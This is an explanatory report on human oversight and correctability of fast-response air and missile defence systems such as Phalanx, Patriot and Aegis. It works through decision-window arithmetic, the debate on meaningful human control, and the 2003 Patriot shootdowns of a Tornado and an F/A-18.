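# Human oversight and correctability of automated military systems that must act within seconds

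## Weapons that must fire within seconds

A fast-response system is a military system that must detect a threat and act on it within seconds or a few minutes, and that automates some or all of the steps. Most of these systems defend things such as ships, air bases, towns or tanks. They exist because a missile, rocket or drone can hit its target before the crew that detected it has had time to examine it and discuss what to do. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. Ship-mounted close-in weapons are reportedly the most widespread type, with about 2,000 held by more than 45 states.

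The same speed makes these weapons hard to oversee. People who cannot judge each shot may still be able to interrupt the weapon, restrict its targets beforehand, or adjust and re-approve it after the fighting stops. How well these controls work depends on how many seconds people have to act and which steps the weapon performs without them.

### The main families

A warship's last defence is often a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. Navies began to want such guns after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles in 1967. Before then, designers had focused mostly on aircraft. The American Phalanx went to sea in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, which works out at about 20 seconds of firing. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian AK-630M do the same job, and a land version of Phalanx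 has defended bases in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells.

Missile defence works at longer range. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's missiles to a radar that can follow more than 100 targets. Patriot, which the U.S. Army declared operational in 1985, defends ground sites against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Both have killed people by mistake, Aegis when it was used to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Patriot when it shot down two allied jets in 2003. The software in Israel's Iron Dome predicts where an incoming rocket will land, and the battery holds its fire if the rocket is heading for open ground.

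Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, are mounted on armoured vehicles. Small radars around the hull detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, and a launcher fires a countermeasure to intercept it close to the vehicle. Bode and Watts acknowledge that these systems have autonomous features but leave them out of their survey, and they call for closer study of how crews interact with them.

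Counter-drone systems are assembled more loosely, with command software connecting radars and cameras to guns, missiles or jammers. Many of the drones they face are slow compared with missiles, but cheap enough that an attacker can send many at once.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one use of the weapon against one target or group of targets, from detection to assessment of the result. It begins when a sensor detects a signal that stands out from sea, weather or ground. The system then tracks the object by joining successive signals into a path with a speed and a direction. The crew or the system classifies the object as hostile, friendly or neutral. For aircraft, this usually depends on the path, the zones and flight routes that planners have loaded into the system, and the aircraft's reply, or failure to reply, to an electronic request for identification. The crew or the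 system then decides whether to fire, which target to fire at first and which weapon to use. After the weapon fires, the crew or the software assesses whether the target is gone, and if it is not, the sequence resumes.

The order of the steps matters for oversight because a mistake in one step carries into later ones. If the software has classified an airliner as a missile, the operator at the decision step sees a missile symbol, with little on the screen to show that the classification is wrong.

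Phalanx can detect, track and fire on a target without human action. Watts and Bode (2021) reproduce its automatic cycle in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*. The search radar acquires an inbound object at 10 miles, and the software starts tracking it and assigns it a priority. At 5 miles, once the software has confirmed the threat, a second radar locks on. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles and continues until the target is destroyed or disabled, then switches to the next target or stops. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the design also allows manual override, in which a person stops or changes what the system is doing.

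Patriot's software evaluates all tracks, identifies those that are hostile and threatening, and ranks them. In semi-automatic mode it then waits for the operator's command to engage. In automatic mode it carries out the engagements itself, though the operator can override any of its engagement decisions, according to the U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in 2017 for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Patriot's immediate predecessor, so the real novelty was the automatic mode.

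Aegis can also be operated in more than one way. In *The shield of the fleet*, a U.S. Navy article, Watermolen (2025) describes operators who select the weapon while the software calculates timing and intercept points. Against cruise missiles, the crew can instead put Aegis into an automatic mode.

Counter-drone defence still involves the most manual work. Grigoraș and Mușat report in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that even the American command software for short-range air defence relies on operators to identify each track and to activate weapons against it one at a time. They argue for more automation, so they have a reason to stress the drawbacks of manual work.

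| Family | What the machine can do alone | Where people act |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun (Phalanx) | All six steps, in automatic mode | Choose the mode, override; give the order to fire in manual mode |
| Ship missile defence (Aegis) | Detect, track, calculate the intercept; also engage, in automatic mode | Choose the mode and, outside automatic mode, the weapon |
| Ground missile defence (Patriot) | Detect, track, rank threats; also launch, in automatic mode | Command each engagement in semi-automatic mode; override in either |
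| Vehicle active protection | Everything from detection to firing | Switch the system on or off |
| Counter-drone command software | Mainly detection and the display of tracks | Identify, decide, fire |

The entry for vehicles is an inference from the time available, which is too short for any other arrangement.

### The time budget

For a ship facing a low-flying missile, the curve of the earth sets the upper limit on warning, since a ship's radar cannot detect what lies below its horizon. With the usual allowance for the way air bends radio waves, a radar at height h₁ can first detect a missile at height h₂ (both in metres) at a distance in kilometres of roughly

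d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 m from at most a little over 27 km away, or 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24). A missile at 300 m/s, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one at 850 m/s takes about 32. At these speeds, the published Phalanx distances, read as statute miles, give the following times to impact.

| Distance from the ship | At 300 m/s | At 850 m/s |
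|---|---|---|
| Radar horizon, about 27 km | 90 s | 32 s |
| Phalanx search radar acquires, 10 miles (16 km) | 54 s | 19 s |
| Second radar locks on, 5 miles (8 km) | 27 s | 9 s |
| Gun opens fire, about 2 miles (3.2 km) | 11 s | 4 s |
| Last 2 km | 7 s | 2.4 s |

Oversight depends on the decision window, which is the time between when a person has usable information and the last moment a choice can still change the outcome. Suppose a Phalanx operator has something worth judging only when the second radar locks on. The operator then has about 16 seconds before the gun fires its first round at the slower missile, and fewer than six for the faster one. In that time the operator has to read the display, form a view and reach the control.

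A longer-range weapon does not necessarily allow more time before launch, because the interceptor needs time to fly. An interceptor that averages 700 m/s (an assumed figure) and has to meet the 850 m/s missile 10 km from the ship must fly for about 14 seconds. The missile covers 12 km in that time, so the ship must launch when the missile is still 22 km away, only about six seconds after it crossed the horizon. Intercepting at 5 km instead allows nearly 19 seconds before launch but leaves little room for a second attempt.

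The weapons also take up some of this time in responding. Watts and Bode list response times of 5–6 seconds for Goalkeeper, 4–6 for the Russian Pantsir-S1 and 10–12 for the Buk-M2, a larger Russian missile system. They drew the figures from open sources, including manufacturers' brochures, and warn that they could not check the systems' exact capabilities. The figures still give a rough idea of the delay's effect, since a missile flying at 850 m/s travels about 5 km in six seconds.

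A rocket fired at a vehicle from 50 m away at 300 m/s arrives in 0.17 seconds, which is less time than most people need to press a button when a light comes on. Better displays or training will not give a person enough time to make a judgement.

With drones, the time an operator has for each target depends on how many arrive together. A single drone flying at 50 m/s and detected 5 km away leaves 100 seconds, enough for a careful look. If ten arrive together, an operator who handles each track by hand has about 10 seconds for each. Grigoraș and Mușat add that attackers use terrain to delay detection, so operators may well have less time than this.

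### Three roles for people

A person can approve each shot. The weapon does not fire until the operator acts, so any hesitation delays the shot. Militaries often call this having a human "in the loop".

A person can instead supervise the weapon, which fires unless they stop it in time. This is usually called having a human "on the loop". Patriot in automatic mode and Phalanx both work this way.

Alternatively, a person can set limits beforehand on which kinds of target the system may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions. These limits define the system's standing permission, the set of actions it may take without fresh human input. The person who sets them may not be monitoring the system when it fires.

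One system can combine these roles. Somebody always sets limits, even where an operator also approves every launch, and on an armoured vehicle setting limits is practically the only human role left. Formal labels can also mislead about which role a person has. Bode and Watts use a finer, five-level scale, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, which runs from people deliberating over specific targets down to programs that attack with no human involvement. They point out that two of the middle levels tend to merge in practice. Where the software picks the target and a person must approve it, time pressure can reduce the approval to a brief chance to object.

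In March 2018 an Iron Dome battery launched interceptors in response to heavy machine-gun fire in Gaza. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, blamed an over-sensitive system and denied that anyone had made an error. "We had five seconds to decide", he said, as quoted by Watts and Bode. Official descriptions of Iron Dome put a person in the loop, but in five seconds the crew had time to press a button and little chance of discovering that the supposed rockets were bullets.

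Official statements can leave unclear what a human must authorise. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering a parliamentary question to the UK Ministry of Defence, named Phalanx as an exception to the rule that people acquire the targets, but added that a human must still authorise weapons release. That could mean ordering each burst of fire or switching the gun to automatic for the next hour, which are very different kinds of control.

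People who study these weapons disagree about how much human supervision is worth. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) classes Aegis and Patriot as "human-supervised autonomous" weapons and treats their ability to revert quickly to human control as reassuring. Bode and Watts, who want new international law, argue that the operator needs more than the ability to stop the weapon. The operator must also understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening outside, and be able to question the machine's choice. By the arithmetic above, these conditions are hard to meet for a fast missile at close range but much easier for a single aircraft 100 km away.

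### Rules and learned software

The software in these weapons comes in two broad kinds. In one, rule-based software, engineers write the conditions themselves. A simplified rule might mark an object as a threat if it is closing on the ship, flies below a certain height, exceeds a certain speed and returns no friendly identification signal. Library matching is similar. CNAS describes algorithms that compare an object's characteristics with a stored list of approved targets; if the object is not on the list, the weapon does not attack.

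To build learned software, engineers supply labelled recordings, such as radar echoes marked as drones, birds or waves, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. The software can detect patterns that engineers would struggle to specify, but its behaviour on data unlike the examples is hard to predict. CNAS, which favours adding AI to weapons, warns of this brittleness.

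When a written rule causes a fault, an engineer can often find the condition that misfired and change it. Correcting learned software usually means retraining it on more or better examples, then checking that nothing else has changed. Systems built on written rules can still be unpredictable, because a large system has many rules and a threshold that suits the open sea may be wrong beside a busy airport.

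Older fielded systems were designed around fixed rules and target matching, and the public descriptions of Phalanx and Patriot are consistent with this. The clearest evidence of learned software concerns Aegis. Watermolen reports that machine learning now speeds up its radar processing by filtering out background noise so that small drones stand out, which places this use at the detection step. On its product page, *Aegis Combat System*, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin also credits "artificial intelligence" with improving decision making and reaction time, but does not specify the technique or the step it serves.

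Weapon software described as "artificial intelligence" does not necessarily use machine learning. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, applied the term to weapon software that was already 15 to 20 years old. American officials have also used it for the Iron Dome function that determines whether a rocket threatens people, which ordinary trajectory calculations could do. Russian press reports from 2018 to 2020 described an AI-enabled control system for Pantsir that selects tactics, but they relied partly on unnamed military sources and gave no technical account. Grigoraș and Mușat propose using learned software to help identify drones, with people keeping the final say over identification and automated processes handling the response. None of these accounts establishes that learned software makes the decision to fire in a fielded system. Armed forces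 publish little about the matter, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that no such system exists.

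## What it means for such a system to be correctable

Correctability is the degree to which people can notice that a system is wrong and change its behaviour before the harm happens or happens again. A system is wrong, in this sense, when it does something its commander would not have wanted if they had known all the facts, even if every part of it worked as its designers intended. An example is an Iron Dome battery that mistakes machine-gun fire for rockets.

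The definition covers both stopping a gun before it fires on an airliner, which prevents the harm, and changing the gun's settings afterwards, which can protect only later airliners. When a weapon fires within seconds, a crew can often do no more than change the settings afterwards.

### The condition during an engagement

To correct a system during an engagement, people must finish three tasks before the effect becomes irreversible:

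N + D + A < E

N is the time a person takes to notice that something is wrong, D is the time to decide how to respond, and A is the time to reach the control and for the system to react. E is the time until the effect becomes irreversible. The total N + D + A and E both start when evidence of the error reaches the person, so E is in effect the decision window, which for a gun ends when it fires the first round.

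Suppose, for illustration, that an operator needs ten seconds to stop the gun, with four to notice, five to decide and one to act. Real crews vary a good deal. If the object is moving at 300 m/s, the Phalanx operator described earlier has about 16 seconds between the second radar's lock-on and the first round, and can stop the gun with about six seconds to spare. At 850 m/s the window is under six seconds, so the same operator is more than four seconds too late.

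For drones, the left-hand side grows with the number of targets. In the earlier example of ten drones arriving together, suppose a gun opens fire automatically once they come within 1 km. That gives the operator 80 seconds before the gun fires. If each identification takes 10 seconds to check, the operator will still have two drones unchecked when the firing starts.

The calculation favors the operator because it assumes that the evidence is available from the start. If the sign that the Phalanx has locked on to an aircraft appears only seven seconds after lock-on, the operator has nine seconds instead of 16 in the case of the slower object, and runs out of time there too.

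A system can also be wrong by not firing. The irreversible effect is then the missile hitting the ship, and the deadline is the last moment at which a launch can still prevent it. In the earlier interceptor example, the ship had about six seconds to launch in order to intercept the missile 10 km out. If the software has marked that missile as friendly, an operator who takes 10 seconds to correct the error can only intercept it later, at 5 km.

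### Four timescales of correction

People who cannot correct an engagement may still be able to correct the system later. The table shows who can do so and how. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| When | Time available | Who can correct | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| During an engagement | Seconds to minutes | Operator, watch officer | Withhold approval, cancel an attack, leave automatic mode |
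| Between engagements | Minutes to days | Unit commander, crew, maintainers | Change the mode, narrow the permitted targets, area or hours, adjust sensors and thresholds |
| Between software versions | Weeks to years | Manufacturer's engineers, military testers, legal reviewers | Rewrite a rule or retrain the software, test it, approve or refuse the release |
| Reliance on the system | Months to years | Service chiefs, ministers, legislators | Remove the weapon from a role, replace it, stop buying it |

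*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes three kinds of human control. People can limit the weapon's use, including its targets, area and hours; they can control its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out; and they can supervise the weapon and intervene. The study's main concern is that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The limits a commander sets beforehand to prevent errors are therefore partly guesses, and correction means changing them after an engagement has shown where they were wrong.

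Such changes work only if the system cannot undo them. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. Without that, a system could resume attacking a type of target that a commander had removed from its list earlier that day.

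The slower timescales depend on the faster ones to contain the damage in the meantime. If a fault recurs at a steady rate, the average number of repeats before it is fixed is

repeats = engagements per day × share that go wrong × days until the fix

If a battery fights 40 engagements a day and gets one in 200 wrong, it can be expected to make 18 more mistakes during the 90 days engineers need to release new software. If the commander can bar it from engaging the affected type of target within an hour, the expected number falls below 0.01, but the battery may then fail to engage a real threat of that type.

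A cap on engagements can limit the harm from a fault that nobody has noticed. The GGE draft includes the number of engagements among the things states should limit. If a battery that makes one mistake per 200 engagements on average must stop for human review after 20, it will average 0.1 mistakes before each review. Real errors are likely to cluster, however, because the flight path or weather that caused the first may still be present for the second. A tight cap could also leave a base undefended during a raid.

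Removing a weapon from service addresses faults that new settings or software cannot fix. It is also the hardest correction to make in wartime, because a navy that distrusts its last-resort gun still needs a way to stop incoming missiles.

### Reliability and accountability

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should under stated conditions, while correctability concerns what people can do when it does something else. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements and that nobody can stop would do harm as often as one that errs once in 100 but whose crew catches nine errors in ten. If conditions changed so that each erred ten times as often, both would do harm ten times in 1,000 engagements. The crew of the correctable weapon would also catch about 90 errors instead of nine, and that increase would warn them of the problem, whereas the only warning from the other weapon would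 be the losses it caused.

Reliability and correctability still affect each other. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that testing, and requirements that targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable, are "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". Predictability helps because an operator who knows how the weapon normally behaves can spot a departure sooner, which shortens N. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts' final report, issued in September, affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, blames the omission on late demands from some states, including Russia and the United States.

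Accountability determines who answers for the harm. It can exist even where nobody could have prevented that harm, since a court can hold a commander responsible for switching on a weapon that then fired in a fifth of a second. But the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reply in effect that somebody is always responsible, because a weapon's deployment always follows a chain of human decisions.

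Both positions can be right because they concern different people. An investigator can usually identify the officer who authorised the weapon, but blaming the operator who had five seconds and a misleading screen is much harder to justify. Accountability also helps correction at the slower timescales, since an inquiry into who was responsible may uncover the fault, but it cannot make the operator react faster.

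### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and summarise two influential accounts of it. One, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, builds on a theory of moral responsibility. To be responsible for an act, a person must own the process that leads to it, and that process must recognise and respond to reasons for and against the act. On the face of it, a weapon could meet these conditions without a stop button if its rules closely followed the reasons of the people who set them.

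Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, define human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system and so achieve a desired effect or reduce harm, now or in the future. This definition comes closest to correctability because it requires both information and time and covers effects beyond the present engagement.

Hepworth and colleagues also describe four elements that the legal scholars Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Musco Eklund found in existing definitions:

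- Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon.
- They have a means of intervening, and enough time to use it.
- The weapon is well designed and tested, so that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- A framework of accountability covers its whole life.

Meaningful human control is broader than correctability because it also includes reliability and accountability. Of its elements, human intervention is the hardest to achieve with fast weapons.

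Even those who want operators to be able to intervene disagree about how much control they need. The law lecturer Elliot Winter reports in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that positions in Eklund's survey range from the ability to cancel, suspend or modify an attack to direct control "at all times". Winter favours the strict end and complains that the GGE chair's list of control measures leaves out intervention. The list does include timely deactivation, which is surely a form of intervention, but an operator who can only switch off a ship's defences must expose the ship to every missile in order to spare one airliner. The ability to cancel a single attack would let the operator spare the airliner while keeping the defences on.

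Several governments resist any general duty to intervene. Türkiye told the GGE in September that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of use, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Russia wants states to choose their own forms and methods of control, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. The GGE's chair had earlier asked delegations whether people can, in some situations, exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

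In November 2026, states gave experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", under which a commander sets the purpose and bounds of a mission and the machine acts within them, as a trusted subordinate would. They argue that an enemy can cut the link a supervisor relies on, and that direct control sacrifices the speed for which a force bought the system. The point about speed is hard to dispute when a missile is a few seconds away, but it does not show that a force should give up intervention where time allows. If a commander relies only on bounds set in advance, they can correct those bounds for the next engagement but cannot intervene in the current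 one.

### Four test cases

**A stop button without information.** The operator can press the button within a second but has no evidence of an error, so N has no limit. Suppose one engagement in 100 is wrong and the operator presses the button at random in a tenth of all engagements. On average, the operator stops 99 proper attacks for every wrongful one. The weapon would satisfy a rule that required only timely deactivation, but it can hardly be corrected during the engagement. The button becomes useful once information arrives from elsewhere, as when another ship radios that the target is friendly.

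A vehicle commander may know exactly when the active protection system is likely to misfire, but a rocket fired at close range arrives before anyone can act on that knowledge. The commander therefore cannot correct the system during the engagement. Between engagements, the system may be quite correctable, because the commander can use the same knowledge to switch it off before infantry walk alongside or to report the conditions in which it goes wrong.

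A jammer drowns out a drone's radio or navigation signals, and the interference ends when the operator switches it off. A crew that jams a friendly drone by mistake can therefore correct the error after the jamming has begun. If the drone circles when it loses its link, 20 seconds of wrongful jamming delays it by little more than 20 seconds. After launching an interceptor missile by mistake, a crew can correct the error only if it can order the missile to destroy itself in flight, in which case E also includes part of the flight time.

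However, the jammer's advantage depends on what happens to the drone. In the inequality, E is the time until the first serious consequence that nobody can reverse, which may come well before the jamming stops. If the drone crashes five seconds after losing its link, E is five seconds, and switching off the jammer after ten seconds restores the signal but doesn't undo the crash. The same interference may also disrupt a rescue helicopter's navigation. A jammer that wrongly fails to activate can also let an armed drone through, which is as irreversible as a missile launch.

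A system whose faults people can repair only after a loss is correctable only in the weaker sense that they can prevent the loss from being repeated. Patriot shot down two allied jets in 2003 in separate engagements, so a correction made after the first could at best have saved the second. The value of this kind of correctability depends on the size of a single loss and on how many engagements take place before investigators find the cause. A repair within a day may be good enough after a mistaken shot at an unmanned drone, but it would come too late for the people aboard an airliner.

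A force can sometimes find a fault before it causes a loss by examining near misses, such as cases where the software misclassified a track but the operator stopped the attack. This requires the system to record its classifications and the reasons for them, and someone to review the records even when nothing was hit.

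## Human override when there are only seconds

To override a fast-response system, an operator has to notice that something needs attention, understand what the system is doing, doubt its answer, decide what to do instead and reach the control in time. Failing at any of these steps has the same effect as having no override. In the inequality N + D + A < E, understanding, doubting and deciding all have to fit inside D.

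Much of the public evidence on how human override fails when there are only seconds to act comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Both were unintended engagements, meaning that the force struck people its commander and operators did not mean to attack.

### Noticing, understanding and doubting

Errors are hard to notice partly because there is so little to watch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an email from Major General Michael Vane at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school. Vane asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By Hawley's count, U.S. Patriot units fought 11 engagements during the invasion. There were 40 U.S. batteries, according to MIT Technology Review, so most crews probably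 never fired. Hawley, who led the Army's work on vigilance after the shootdowns, concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Operators who have been watching instead of controlling are slower to detect a fault and to step in.

They also have to know which mode the system is in and what evidence a symbol is based on. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight known problems by how badly each could damage a mission, from 1 (mildest) to 8 (worst).

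| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the situation | 5.1 |
| Tunnel vision | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what the system is doing (mode awareness) | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
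| Managing settings and controlling fire at the same time | 2.8 |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. The soldiers ranked it near the bottom, most often giving it a score of 1. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on Patriot, worried about it more than the others did. Drzymala and colleagues suspect that soldiers who know the system better see this danger better, though the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical test. The scores are soldiers' opinions about what could go wrong, and a soldier who trusts a machine too much is unlikely to report that as a problem.

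*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two opposite mistakes that automation bias can cause. An operator may do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, which in air defence can let a missile through, or may follow the machine when it is wrong, which can kill a friendly crew.

The more friendly aircraft there are, the more an operator should doubt a missile symbol. Suppose that a radar covers 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles during a campaign. The software recognises every missile but also marks one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It will display 20 missile symbols, and 10 of them will be friendly aircraft. An operator who believes every missile symbol will therefore be wrong half the time, even though the software identifies 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. Friendly flights probably far outnumbered enemy missiles in 2003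 too, since Patriot shot down only eight or nine Iraqi missiles in the whole campaign, according to MIT Technology Review.

### How long it takes

In an April 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation. It says their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. ARI gives no separate reference for these two numbers. The nearest citations are to a 2017 laboratory study of automated driving by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter, and a 2011 Canadian report on decision aids for telling friend from foe. ARI also argues that automation bias increases when people have less time, citing a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, but gives no effect size.

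Results from driving apply only loosely to air defence. A driver can look through the windscreen, whereas a Patriot operator sees symbols that the software has already chosen. A driver who is asked to take over at least knows that something is wrong, but an operator gets no such warning when the software misclassifies an aircraft. Laboratory volunteers also expect something to happen during the session. Braking unnecessarily usually does a driver little harm, while an operator who wrongly stops an engagement may be killed by the missile. However, Patriot crews have training that most drivers lack, and they can share the work. Three to seven seconds is therefore best treated as the time needed to take in a scene, before any doubting or deciding.

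Two of the 11 U.S. Patriot combat engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a crude error rate of 18%. With so few cases, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate also counts only launches and leaves out any false symbols that crews rejected, so it doesn't measure how often an operator's doubt prevented a mistaken launch.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

At 23:48 Greenwich time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification request and received no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed both airmen in the Tornado. This account follows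 the British Board of Inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, and says the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and hit the jet at a range of 25 km. Checking 50 tracks in a minute would have allowed 1.2 seconds for each. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the false classification to the jet's destruction, including the interceptor's flight. ARI gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact and cites Hawley, whose paper contains no such figure. The Board's estimate is better supported because the Board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Ten seconds would make this mainly a case of too little time, but if the crew had a minute, the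 bigger problem was that they had almost nothing to make them doubt the symbol.

Several separate faults left the crew without evidence that the aircraft was friendly. The battery's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by broad criteria meant to cover models from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Board thought the criteria should have fitted the known Iraqi threat much more tightly. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted identification requests, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The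 Board thought that with that picture they would probably have recognised the aircraft as friendly.

The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training used generic threats and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The Board concluded that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting could have prevented the deaths, but if the symbol had correctly shown a missile, waiting would have exposed the crew to it.

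The American inquiry put more weight on the aircraft. U.S. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's software, rules, training or operation.

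### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the track was false and that investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for a launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but detected the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier. The interceptor hit his aircraft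 and killed him.

Hawley believes that the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. Under the standby rule, a human had to act before every launch, but the rule failed because the same act could mean "get ready" or "fire", depending on a setting at the batteries. Hawley does not say how much time was available. Slides on the case from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, so the director would have expected to have less time than that.

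Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it said that two batteries mistook the jet itself for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. In that version, the crews were tracking a real aircraft and could in principle have recognised it, whereas in Hawley's even a perfect reading of the track would have shown only that nothing was there. The summary did not explain the misidentification, so the disagreement remains open. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the release took more than 20 months because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings.

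Patriot operators can abort an interceptor after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

Even a doubtful operator can have good reason to let a launch go ahead. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides put the possible cost of failing to launch in the thousands of deaths and the cost of hitting a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. If the interceptor always works and the operator wants to minimise expected deaths, they should fire whenever

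p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability that the threat is real, F is the number of deaths from a wrong launch and M is the number from a missed threat. With F = 10 and M = 1,000, the threshold is about 1%, so an operator who is 95% sure that a track is false should still fire. But M is a worst case here. If the supposed missile is heading for a small outpost and would kill 10 people, the threshold rises to 50%. An operator therefore needs to know where the object is going as well as what it is, and on the worst-case figures even well-founded doubt will rarely justify using the power to stop.

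### What changed after 2003

By July 2003, an Army briefing had recommended operating Patriot in manual rather than automatic mode, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefers also wanted safe areas for friendly aircraft, robust communications and no "autonomous fire units", meaning batteries that operate on their own, as the Tornado battery had. They acknowledged that earlier exercises and tests in the region had already shown how few aircraft Patriot crews could positively identify.

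The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, went further after the F/A-18 shootdown and barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley judges that this in effect removed Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on defence against them remained unknown. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017.

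The British recommendations dealt mostly with the information a Patriot crew receives. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for every aircraft to check its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning of any failure in that equipment. These measures would help a crew whether it had a minute or five seconds to decide, because they stop the false symbol from appearing.

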